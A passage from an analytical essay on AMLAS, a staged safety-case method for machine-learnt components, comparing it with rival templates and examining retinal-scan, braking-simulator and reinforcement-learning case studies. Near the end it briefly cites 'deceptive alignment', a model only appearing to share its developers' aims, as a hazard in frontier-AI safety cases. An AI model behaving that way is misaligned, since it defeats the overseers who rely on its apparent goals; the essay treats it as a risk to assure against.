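Most of these reasons support a staged process more strongly than a staged argument. A team could keep a log, set aside its test data, return to earlier work after a failure, and still write one argument at the end. Only the point about building the case incrementally directly supports dividing the argument. Even then, the six AMLAS patterns join under one top claim, so the finished safety case is still a single argument divided into parts.

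Other possible reasons for the stages are inferences. Different people often collect the data, train the model and install it, so separate patterns let each group write the part it knows. The stages also make it harder to neglect a step. Ashmore and colleagues had observed that developers of non-critical components often treat verification lightly. York's experience with the retinal study may also have mattered, because the researchers had to reconstruct an argument for a system that others had already finished.

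### Other designs available by early 2021

A consortium led by the engineering firm Frazer-Nash Consultancy, with York as a partner, also worked on this problem and developed a general safety argument for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Allsopp, Smith and colleagues (2019) presented the interim work that February in *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*. Three months later, McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter (2019) summarised the argument in a short paper with the same title.

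They organised it around five principles that closely follow York's 2013 principles of software safety. McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter (2019) listed nine templates in the slides they showed with the paper. The first has the claim "System is Safe", and later ones cover the system's hazards, the learnt software's contribution to them, and the sufficiency of tests, analyses and reviews.

They had a practical reason to start with the whole system. According to the slides, the failure rates claimed in safety cases for high-integrity systems are about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per hour, while a good AI program might be right more than 95% of the time on a standard test. They estimated that even at 99% accuracy, its failure rate would be at least 1,000 times that of a typical high-integrity system. The comparison is rough, because one figure is per hour and the other is per decision, but it shows why other parts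 of the system, such as conventional software that keeps the machine within safe limits, may have to compensate.

In *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims* (2020), Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues then connected this argument to development. They modelled the machine learning lifecycle as a flow of information, used the model to look systematically for places where dangerous errors could enter, and proposed measures to control them. The paper dates from 11 February, four days after York's presentation in New York, so two groups published very similar ideas within a week.

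York's researchers began with desirable properties, such as accurate labels, whereas Allsopp and colleagues began with what could go wrong at each step, such as a software tool swapping two labels when it converts a file. Searching for errors is more likely to uncover a fault that the listed properties don't cover.

In *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2020), German researchers Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues presented a pattern for arguing that a learnt component correctly implements its safety requirements. They cited York's patterns of 2019 and 2020, but differed in making their own part of an approach for generating a car's overall safety case. They demonstrated it on a system that avoids pedestrians, and their notes link to a downloadable safety case.

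The most detailed alternative came from the safety company Adelard, whose authors used an extension of Claims, Argument, Evidence (CAE), a graphical notation that serves the same purpose as GSN. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote 135 pages of templates for Dstl, and finished them on 26 February 2021, the month in which York released AMLAS. An interim version was already public. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and it has three supporting claims:

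- The requirements cover all the necessary safety behaviour.
- The system meets them when it enters service.
- It will continue to meet them in the future.

Separate templates cover hazard analysis, safety monitors, a learnt sensor and changes to the system over time. Bloomfield and colleagues also ask engineers to write "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, into the argument. For example, if the argument claims that the test pictures represent the roads where a vehicle will drive, a reviewer could add that none of the pictures shows snow. The team would then have to collect more evidence, restrict the vehicle's use or explain why snow doesn't matter. AMLAS leaves room for such doubts in its justifications, but its patterns have no element that prompts people to challenge a claim.

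Adelard's templates also leave more to the user. Bloomfield and colleagues contrast a legal template for a will, where somebody has already done the thinking, with a Microsoft Word template. They wanted "scaffolding" to help engineers develop their own understanding. AMLAS is closer to the will template because most of its claims are already written. This makes two teams' arguments easier to compare, but also makes it easier to fill in the blanks without much thought.

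Finally, the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group wrote a set of objectives, published by the Safety Critical Systems Club (2020), that cover three levels of a system, namely the computation, the architecture around it and the whole platform. In a self-driving car, for example, route planning is a computation, and checking whether the planned route is sensible belongs to the architecture. The group deliberately avoided tying its objectives to any lifecycle or argument structure, and acknowledged that nobody had yet proven them through use on a whole autonomous system.

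| Design | Advantage over AMLAS | Disadvantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allsopp and colleagues | Covers system hazards and searches for errors in development | None of the nine templates is specifically about data |
| Wozniak and colleagues | Connects the component to a car's overall safety case, with an example | Written for cars |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Covers the whole system and its later changes, and records doubts | Leaves more of the argument and the order of work to the user |
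| Safety Critical Systems Club | Covers every level and fits any development process | Provides no argument |

Paterson and colleagues later criticised several safety case templates, including those by Bloomfield and others, for not linking the safety case to the development process. The criticism is too harsh on Adelard's report, which has sections on the adequacy of data, the training process and confidence from the development lifecycle. It is fairer if it means that engineers can't follow the report as a sequence of activities. Paterson and colleagues also describe AMLAS as the first method for any industry that covers the whole lifecycle and produces a safety case for the component. The two papers by Allsopp and colleagues together came closer to this than the claim suggests.

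The designs also suit different users. A car manufacturer that has to show a whole vehicle is safe would get more help with hazards and monitoring from Adelard. A supplier that has been given the requirements for one object detector and needs to know what to do next would get more from AMLAS. The Working Group's objectives can be used with either, and Hawkins and colleagues recommend them alongside AMLAS. The Safety Critical Systems Club later added a comparison of its objectives with those of AMLAS.

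Dstl may have helped ideas pass between these groups. It paid for the Frazer-Nash and Adelard projects, and Alec Banks of Dstl was on the distribution list for Adelard's report and reviewed the AMLAS draft. There is no evidence that any particular feature of AMLAS came from its rivals.

### A second scanner in the retinal study

The retinal study includes a failure that shows what the stages add. De Fauw and colleagues had developed their system with one type of scanner, on which it made the wrong referral for 5.5% of patients. When they tried it on scans from a second type, the error rate was 46.6%. The segmentation network, which turns a scan into a map of tissues, had not been trained on such images. They added 152 scans from the second scanner to its training data and retrained it, without changing the classification network that takes the maps as input. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or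 four of 116 patients. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%, so the result doesn't show that the system worked better on the second scanner than on the first.

Suppose the developers had defended the system with a single claim that it performs as well as experts, supported by the 5.5% result. The second scanner makes that claim false, but they can't use the argument to find out why. It lists the data, the setting and the model as context for the same claim and gives no reasons that anyone could re-examine.

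York's fuller 2019 pattern does better because it has separate claim points. The points for the setting, model, training data and test data would all need to be reviewed again, but the comparison with experts could probably stay.

Under AMLAS, the outcome depends first on the description of the component. Hawkins and colleagues use cancer screening to explain that developers must define which types and configurations of imaging device they allow. If the retinal system's description had listed only the first scanner, its top claim would still be true. A clinic that used the second scanner would be outside the scope of the safety case, and nearly half of its referrals would be wrong. If the developers then wanted to allow the second scanner, they would have to reopen these parts:

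| Part of the AMLAS argument | What the developers would have to reconsider |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | The list of scanners, and whether clinics that use the second one have similar patients and the same expert checks |
| Requirements | Whether the requirements for robustness include differences between scanners |
| Data | Whether the data requirements cover both scanners, and whether the new scans and their labels meet them |
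| Learning | The retraining and internal tests of the segmentation network, though probably not the choice of network type |
| Verification | Results on both scanners, because retraining could make the model worse on the first |
| Deployment | Integration with the second scanner, and how the system detects images from a scanner that isn't on the list |

The staged argument helps by identifying a limited question within each stage, but it doesn't confine the problem to one place, because every stage reopens. Compared with the 2019 pattern, it mainly adds the requirements and deployment, and documents where the developers can look for answers. This improvement is useful, but smaller than the contrast with a single unsupported score would suggest.

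The repair was easy because of the system's two-network design, not because of the stages. If a single network had gone straight from scan to referral, the same six stages would have reopened and the developers would have had to retrain the whole model.

AMLAS defines a component as containing a model, and the first version doesn't explain how to argue about two models in sequence. If the developers treated the networks as two components, they would need a claim that maps from either scanner are similar enough as inputs to the second network. If they treated the networks as one component, they might leave out that important claim.

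De Fauw and colleagues found the problem by testing, without a staged argument. A team that followed AMLAS would have had to consider the types of scanner before training anything, but it could still have wrongly assumed that the second type would produce images similar to the first.

### Components that meet their requirements but are unsafe together

McCloskey and colleagues warned that parts of a complex system can each meet their requirements and still interact dangerously. The car in Paterson and colleagues' example could have this problem. Its detector sends the objects it finds to a database with limited capacity, which has to merge or discard some of them. Suppose engineers require the detector to find stop signs in 95% of frames and the database to keep the objects closest to the car. At a crowded junction, the database fills up with nearby pedestrians and discards a stop sign further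 ahead. The car then drives past the sign, even though both parts met their requirements.

Backups can fail in a similar way. If two machine-learnt detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If they were trained on the same images and always miss the same pedestrians, both fail once in 100 cases, 100 times as often. Each detector's safety case would be equally good in both situations.

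Hawkins and colleagues leave the interactions mainly to the engineers responsible for the whole system, but they include two safeguards in AMLAS. While writing the model's requirements, the team has to look for hazardous behaviour that was not visible at system level and add requirements to prevent it. During deployment, the team has to test the integrated system against the system's own safety requirements as well as the component's.

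The integration tests are the stronger safeguard because they could reveal the missed stop sign, though only if someone includes a crowded junction among the scenarios. The team tests the requirements for the whole system, but the claim that these tests support covers only the requirements allocated to the component. AMLAS has no counterpart to the claim in Kelly and McDermid's 1998 pattern that functions are either independent or interact safely.

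The objection is therefore correct about what an AMLAS safety case can prove. This limit is not a serious fault in a method for one component, as long as the safety case for the whole system contains the missing claim. It becomes a serious fault if a buyer or regulator accepts a set of component safety cases as proof that the system is safe.

### The question behind assumption A1.1

Another objection is that AMLAS leaves out the hardest question. Assumption A1.1 is that the system's engineers have given the component the right requirements. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) describes decision-making by a machine without a person's understanding of context as the most fundamental challenge in assuring autonomous systems. Much of that challenge arises before anyone writes a requirement for a detector. For example, engineers have to decide how cautiously a car should approach a child near the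 kerb and how much delay other road users should accept.

The reply that these decisions belong in the system's safety case is reasonable in principle, since the people who train a detector usually have neither the authority nor the knowledge to make them. Writing the assumption into the diagram is also better than leaving it unstated, because a reviewer can see it and ask for the system's safety case.

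In practice, the other safety case may not exist. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning developers often pay too little attention to the system as a whole, and that people in healthcare rarely define the boundaries between systems, services and clinical pathways. They describe this as a weakness of general practice, and count AMLAS's requirement for links to system hazards as a strength. But if nobody has defined the system, a team can't properly complete the first stage of AMLAS. The method exposes this gap but doesn't provide a way to fill it. Adelard's templates are better in this respect because they include the hazard analysis and the validity of the system's requirements.

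AMLAS addresses at least one difficult question about requirements, so the objection goes too far if it implies that the method leaves them all out. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a "semantic gap" between what people want from a component and the explicit requirements that developers can test. A driver or doctor used to interpret vague standards such as "drive carefully" on the spot. For a learnt component, experts and developers have to turn these standards into numbers during design. AMLAS covers this in its second stage, although Hawkins and colleagues still list precise metrics for safety requirements as an open problem.

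### Loops and gaps between the stages

Six numbered stages can give the impression that a team finishes one before starting the next. Picardi and colleagues encouraged this reading in 2020 when they wrote that developers conduct the phases "sequentially", although they also called the process iterative. McCloskey and colleagues doubted that any neat breakdown would work for machine learning. Developers proceed by trial and error, and their decisions depend on one another in a network rather than a hierarchy. McCloskey and colleagues recommended justifying every design step and recording the dependencies.

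The York authors reply that teams should expect to repeat the stages. The overview diagram in AMLAS connects every stage to a line marked "Feedback and Iterate", and Paterson and colleagues explain that they left the individual loops out of the detailed diagrams for readability. This answers the charge that AMLAS is a strict sequence, but it doesn't fully answer McCloskey and colleagues, because a team told only to iterate still doesn't know which earlier claims a change has undermined. The letters on the documents help the team trace where it used each one, but the team still has to work out the consequences of the change itself.

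Gaps between stages are a more serious concern, because everyone can do their own part correctly and still produce a dangerous result. In one AMLAS example, a detector has to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. Suppose the labellers mark the middle of each figure. A person pushing a pram towards the road might measure 1.5 metres from front to back, so the front of the pram would be 75 cm closer to the traffic than the labelled point. A model that learns these labels perfectly will pass the internal tests and verification, because the training, internal test and verification data all use the same labelling convention.

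Hawkins and colleagues anticipate this case with an example data requirement that labellers record the point closest to the road. More generally, the team has to write a report explaining why the data requirements preserve the intent of the model's requirements. This is a good safeguard because someone has to consider the connection between the two stages before collecting any data.

Other connections have weaker support. Formal verification requires engineers to translate a safety requirement into a mathematical property. The verification pattern gives a written justification that the translation is adequate, but no evidence. Hawkins and colleagues also leave undeveloped the pattern's claims that the test computer resembles the one in the final system and that the formal model represents the learnt model and its environment.

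Paterson and colleagues describe a team that develops a model with one software library but has to use a lighter one on a car's computer. The lighter library stores the model's parameters less precisely, so the car runs a slightly different model from the one the team verified. The team therefore has to repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware.

Adelard's approach requires more than AMLAS when engineers replace one claim with another. If they replace "the system is safe" with "the system meets these requirements", for example, they must also support the claim that the two are equivalent. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave these extra claims out of their diagrams to save space, but expect a real safety case to include them. AMLAS would benefit from the same rule wherever results pass from one stage to another, although teams would then have more claims to support.

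## How the component boundary was tested and revised, 2021 to 2026

Engineers using the first version of AMLAS had to find their own support for assumption A1.1, that the requirements allocated to the component are right. York published guidance on how to do this in July 2022. By then outside users were trying AMLAS, and they had more trouble with the work at its boundary than with the work inside its stages.

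### SACE, a process for the whole system

SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) is York's process for building the safety case of a complete autonomous system, such as a delivery robot or a driverless shuttle bus. Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) released the first version as *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. Two of its six authors, Richard Hawkins and Ibrahim Habli, had also written AMLAS. In the University of York announcement, Hawkins said that the assurance process had to cover the system, its environment and the interactions within it.

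Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) revised the guidance in July 2026, mainly in its verification stage. The revised version has 31 activities in eight stages:

| Stage | What engineers do |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Operating context | Define what the system does by itself, where, and in which scenarios |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Find combinations of scenario, surroundings and decision that could cause harm |
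| 3. Safe operating concept | Specify how the system must behave to prevent that harm |
| 4. Safety requirements | Derive and validate requirements for each level of the design |
| 5. Design | Show that the design at each level can meet its requirements |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for dangers that the design itself introduces |
| 7. Operation out of context | Keep the system safe when it leaves its intended conditions |
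| 8. Verification | Show that the subsystems and the whole system meet their requirements |

Each stage of SACE, like those of AMLAS, ends with engineers instantiating an argument pattern. York used stages for a whole system too, so the choice of stages didn't depend on limiting the method to one component. SACE also brings back the "tiers" of York's 2013 software argument, which AMLAS lacks, this time starting from the whole system.

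One of the SACE examples, a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, shows how the results could be used in AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues want the bus's engineers to define children and adults separately, because "people" would hide differences that matter for safety. Suppose the engineers identify a hazardous scenario in which the bus doesn't slow down near a child. They decide that it must slow down whenever a child is within ten metres, and derive a requirement for the perception subsystem to report children at that distance. An AMLAS team can turn this into a requirement for a model and ask for enough pictures of children. If the engineers had defined only "people", the team could have met every later requirement using only pictures of adults.

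There is a small gap between SACE and AMLAS. SACE ends with requirements for subsystems, such as perception, and Hawkins and colleagues leave the requirements for individual components to other guidance, naming AMLAS for machine-learnt components. AMLAS includes allocating requirements to the component but has no activity for validating that allocation. Engineers can fill this gap by repeating the SACE argument pattern at component level, because the pattern requires them to show at every level that they have broken the requirements down correctly.

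SACE assumes that engineers already have a conventional safety process, including a search for common causes of failure that should catch two detectors with the same blind spot. It also assumes that somebody has defined "sufficiently safe", and it leaves law, ethics, groups of cooperating systems and the management of safety in operation to others. An engineer can now support assumption A1.1 with an argument, but that argument depends on a decision about acceptable risk that neither method provides.

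### Two healthcare companies

*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the practice of two companies. "Manufacturer A's" software acts as a second reader of mammograms and helps radiologists decide which patients to recall. "Manufacturer B" predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care, so that its staff can coach them. The lead researcher, Shakir Laher of NHS Digital, prepared questions on each stage of AMLAS, and the team discussed them with each company in three one-hour online workshops.

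The review was not independent. Habli was a co-author, Laher was also affiliated with York, and the AAIP funded the project. The other authors included employees of two health technology companies. Nobody wrote a safety case for the review, so it records what the companies thought they could do with AMLAS.

Both companies accepted that an analysis of the whole system should come first, and were confident they could produce the documents for the scoping stage. But neither explicitly derived its model's requirements from the system's safety requirements. They mostly inferred safety from performance. Manufacturer A argued that a model that makes more accurate decisions is safer, but added that the safety of the whole service depends on more than performance metrics.

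Manufacturer B's targets were for the model to miss no cases associated with extreme events such as death, and to have an "area under the curve" above 0.80. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who will need care than to one who won't. It doesn't determine how many patients the company will miss, because that also depends on the score at which staff decide to call someone. Laher and colleagues warned that such metrics could compromise safety if they weren't specific enough to the context, for example to different types of patient.

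The stages caused fewer problems because they resemble what developers already do. Both companies kept some data back for testing, and both trained and tested models repeatedly. They were missing the assurance work that AMLAS adds:

- Neither company set safety requirements for its data.
- Neither used a development log for safety. Manufacturer B suggested logging only changes to the steps with the most effect on performance, because engineers might see safety as extra work that takes them away from their main job.
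- Manufacturer B agreed with keeping the verification data from the developers but called it "tricky", since additional data might be hard to obtain.

The companies had the most difficulty with the last stage, deployment. AMLAS makes the manufacturer responsible for safe deployment, but a hospital has to fit the software into its own computer systems and clinical routines. Manufacturer A runs its model on data from each new site and recalibrates it if necessary, so it can't treat deployment as a single event. Laher and colleagues wanted AMLAS to give the hospital an explicit role and to add stages for routine monitoring and modification. They concluded that the method suited healthcare, with supplementary guidance for the sector. The English health service has since published such guidance.

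### An emergency-braking system in a simulator

In the most thorough outside test, Markus Borg of the Swedish research institute RISE and nine colleagues, including engineers from four companies, built a complete safety case for a learnt component and described it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. A neural network finds pedestrians in the camera images, and the system brakes if the vehicle is about to hit one. The team believed that this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its authors. They published the software and the safety case under an open-source licence.

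The team chose a minimal set of operating conditions, but the safety case for this one component was still large. Limiting the method to a component evidently doesn't make the work small, and a car with several learnt components would need such a case for each.

The boundary was also less sharp in practice than in the AMLAS diagrams. Borg and his colleagues place the scoping stage at the systems engineering level and call its interplay with the rest of the safety work "fundamental". They tested both whether the network found pedestrians and whether the vehicle braked, because many safety violations can't be detected by testing the model alone. SMIRK also relies on a check that rejects inputs unlike the training data.

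They drew three main lessons:

1. Training data from a simulator particularly limit the validity of the negative examples, the images without a pedestrian.
2. Evaluating an object detector is not intuitive, so the team needs training in how to do it.
3. The formula for choosing between candidate models contains essential trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it.

The third lesson is that a decision made in one stage of AMLAS can belong to another. Developers choose the model in the fourth stage, but if they use a formula that weighs missed pedestrians against unnecessary braking, they are also deciding a question about requirements, which belong to the second stage. If only the machine learning engineers see the formula, they may make a safety decision without realising it.

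The project did not test the boundary between companies. The same team designed the braking system and its learnt component, so it could resolve doubts about the requirements itself. A supplier that receives its requirements from a car manufacturer may not be able to do this.

Paterson and colleagues report that the "AI Clinician", which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, raised a similar difficulty at the component boundary. The first two stages of AMLAS were a significant challenge because sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments were unsafe and how the model's output could contribute to them.

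### The 2025 version

The six AMLAS authors published a revised account of the method in the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* in 2025. They kept the limit to one component and the six stages. The first five stages still have the same 14 activities, and nearly all the structural changes are in deployment:

| | Version 1 (2021) | Journal version (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activities | 17 | 18 |
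| Lettered artefacts | 34 | 36 |
| Examples | Many separate ones | One stop-sign detector, followed through all six stages |
| Log kept for deployment | The model's expected errors | Assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs |
| Integration tests | The whole system in operating scenarios | The component on its intended platform |
| Guidance for the wider system | Recommended | Necessary for more complete assurance |

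In the new deployment stage, engineers first record the assumptions that could affect safety if false. These include the type of sensor, the computer, the software libraries and the range of inputs the model is likely to receive. They then check that the real platform matches these assumptions, or show that any difference is harmless. Next, they plan and run the integration tests, and finally instantiate the argument pattern.

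The log should be useful long after launch. For example, if a manufacturer changes its camera supplier two years later, an engineer can look up what the safety case assumed about the camera. Checking the platform also produces evidence on whether the computer used for testing resembles the one in the final system, a question the first version had left undeveloped.

The revision has a drawback that Paterson and colleagues don't discuss. In 2021, a team using AMLAS also had to test the integrated system, which could reveal faults such as the discarded stop sign. The new version leaves out system-level testing, for which the paper refers readers to SACE, and drops the log of expected errors. The boundary is now clearer, but a team that uses AMLAS alone has less protection against components that work on their own but fail when combined.

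Paterson and colleagues now write that AMLAS "has to be combined" with guidance on the wider system, such as SACE or the car industry's ISO 21448.

They also give more weight to monitoring, which they divide into two kinds. Online monitoring compares the component's performance in use with its requirements, and the system switches to another component or mode if performance is too poor. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the surroundings or the organisation that make the requirements themselves unsuitable.

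Their example of the second kind is a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer. After deployment, it emerged that the software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not identified this hazard, and its discovery led to a review of the hazard analysis, which feeds the first stage of AMLAS. The case shows that experience in service can overturn assumption A1.1 after a team has completed all six stages.

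Online monitoring is difficult because a car that fails to detect a stop sign usually has no correct answer to compare with its own, so it has to rely on indirect signs of trouble, such as unfamiliar images. The new argument pattern includes a claim that the developers will manage broken assumptions throughout the component's life, with the assumptions log as context but no supporting evidence. Laher and colleagues had asked for additional stages after deployment, but York expanded the last stage instead. SACE also leaves out the management of safety in operation, so operation is the part of a system's life with the least detailed support in either method.

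Paterson and colleagues list three open questions:

- How can developers define precise metrics for a model's safety requirements?
- How can they justify the desired properties of data, such as balance, on safety grounds?
- How can they monitor whether the requirements and the verification evidence remain valid?

The first two go back to the 2019 survey and the 2020 process, so six years of work had not settled them.

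A footnote limits the paper mainly to "traditional" machine learning, such as neural networks that classify images, and sets aside generative AI such as large language models. The authors also wanted to adapt AMLAS to other kinds of learning, including reinforcement learning, and colleagues at York were already doing this.

### A component that controls the whole vehicle

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, including Hawkins and Simon Burton, adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025). Their version, AMLAS-RL, keeps all six stages and leaves the first unchanged. The main change is to data management, because the model produces its own data by acting and developers can't collect a fixed training set in advance. Instead, they write one plan for training and another for internal tests, while an independent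 team writes a verification plan that the developers don't see.

The example is a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones:

| Measure | Requirement | Internal test, 1,000 trials | Verification, 500 random trials | Verification, 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
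| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Missions that end in a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The separation between stages proved useful here. The model passed the developers' own tests, but when the independent team started some trials close to the obstacle, the vehicle broke two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data management stage to reconsider all three plans.

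The passing results are weaker than they look. An average of 15.94 steps doesn't show that every mission stayed under 20. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true success rate from about 57% to 63%, so the vehicle may reach its goal less than 60% of the time. The collision figure must contain a mistake, since 7.56% of 1,000 trials would be 75.6 collisions.

The verification team also used model checking, a formal method that calculates probabilities from a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour. In the paper's notation, *m* = 2 means that the vehicle has hit the obstacle and *m* = 3 that it has reached the goal. But the properties to be checked are printed as:

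P(*m* = 2) ≥ 0.6 and P(*m* = 3) ≤ 0.1

As printed, these properties require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and to reach its goal in no more than 10%. The researchers appear to have checked the right properties and only misprinted them, since they reported 60.4% successes and 5.8% collisions. But engineers can make the same kind of error when they translate a safety requirement into mathematics, and AMLAS requires only a written justification of that step.

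AMLAS-RL also shows the limits of the component boundary. The learnt controller drives the entire vehicle, so the component's requirements are the same as the system's, and the second stage has nothing to translate. Imrie and colleagues expect less overlap where a controller has only part of the task, such as steering. When a component has full control, the boundary still separates learnt software from the rest of the system, but the component's safety case has to address difficult questions about the whole system's behaviour.

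The stages also overlap. Developers design the reward function in the fourth stage, but it influences which situations the model explores and so determines part of the data that the third stage is supposed to assure. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap and a trial on a physical robot for future work.

Their deployment stage follows version 1 of AMLAS, including its error log and operating scenarios. The journal version had replaced both, so York researchers were using two versions of the sixth stage in the summer of 2025.

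### An argument for general-purpose AI

York responded to the wider range of AI systems with a new argument around AMLAS. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presented it, with BIG standing for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Four of the paper's seven authors had also written AMLAS. The argument covers the whole system, and Habli and colleagues intend it for both narrow AI and general-purpose models.

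According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, BIG builds on three York methods: PRAISE for ethical questions, SACE for the system and AMLAS for learnt components. In the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, John McDermid, one of the authors, described BIG as a step towards integrating and consolidating SACE and AMLAS. York therefore kept the component method as one part of a larger argument instead of extending it to cover everything.

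It is less clear how the AMLAS part would work for a large language model. The University of York's *The BIG Argument* says the approach includes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, but the AMLAS paper published later that year leaves out language models. AMLAS starts from a component's role in one system and environment. A hospital could describe such a role for a language model that summarises patients' notes, but the model's developer can't describe every role customers will give it.

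In another York paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases that AI safety researchers have proposed for frontier models. They argue that these focus too much on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They contrast this with aviation, where an engine's safety depends on engineering decisions throughout its development, and a successful test is only part of the safety case. AMLAS's stages are based on the same principle.

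They also object to dividing the argument into separate safety cases, such as one for pretraining, the first and largest phase of a model's training, because they think this weakens the evaluation of the whole system. The objection applies only partly to AMLAS. Its six arguments join under one claim, but a component's safety case remains separate from the system's.

In Feakins and colleagues' own example, the top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The example considers two hazardous events under that claim: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, developers present an argument about the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The argument is therefore organised by hazard and then by stage, whereas AMLAS leaves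 hazard analysis to the system's engineers and starts with the requirements that result. The example uses evidence from published research, so it illustrates a structure and doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

### The Centre for Assuring Autonomy

The AAIP ended in 2023, and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy replaced it. The new centre, directed by McDermid, is a £10 million partnership between the same two bodies, the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university. The university announced the opening on 3 April 2024 in *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* (2024). The centre's three research priorities are assurance after deployment, autonomy designed around people, and governance. The first is the subject on which both AMLAS and SACE give the least help. The centre also houses a doctoral training programme on AI safety, and three members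 of that programme wrote the 2026 frontier AI paper.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy now maintains AMLAS. Its web page, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, still presents the method in six stages and offers a prototype Microsoft Visio tool that assembles the safety case as engineers add documents. The tool follows version 1.1 of the guidance, according to the University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022). The tool predates the journal version by three years, so it probably doesn't include the new deployment stage.

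The page calls AMLAS "peer-reviewed and validated", but "validated" is too strong, because Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were still evaluating the method through case studies, including how well a component's safety case fits into the system's. The page also quotes the space company Craft Prospect, which applied AMLAS to a simulated satellite mission for monitoring wildfires and is now using it for other space technologies.
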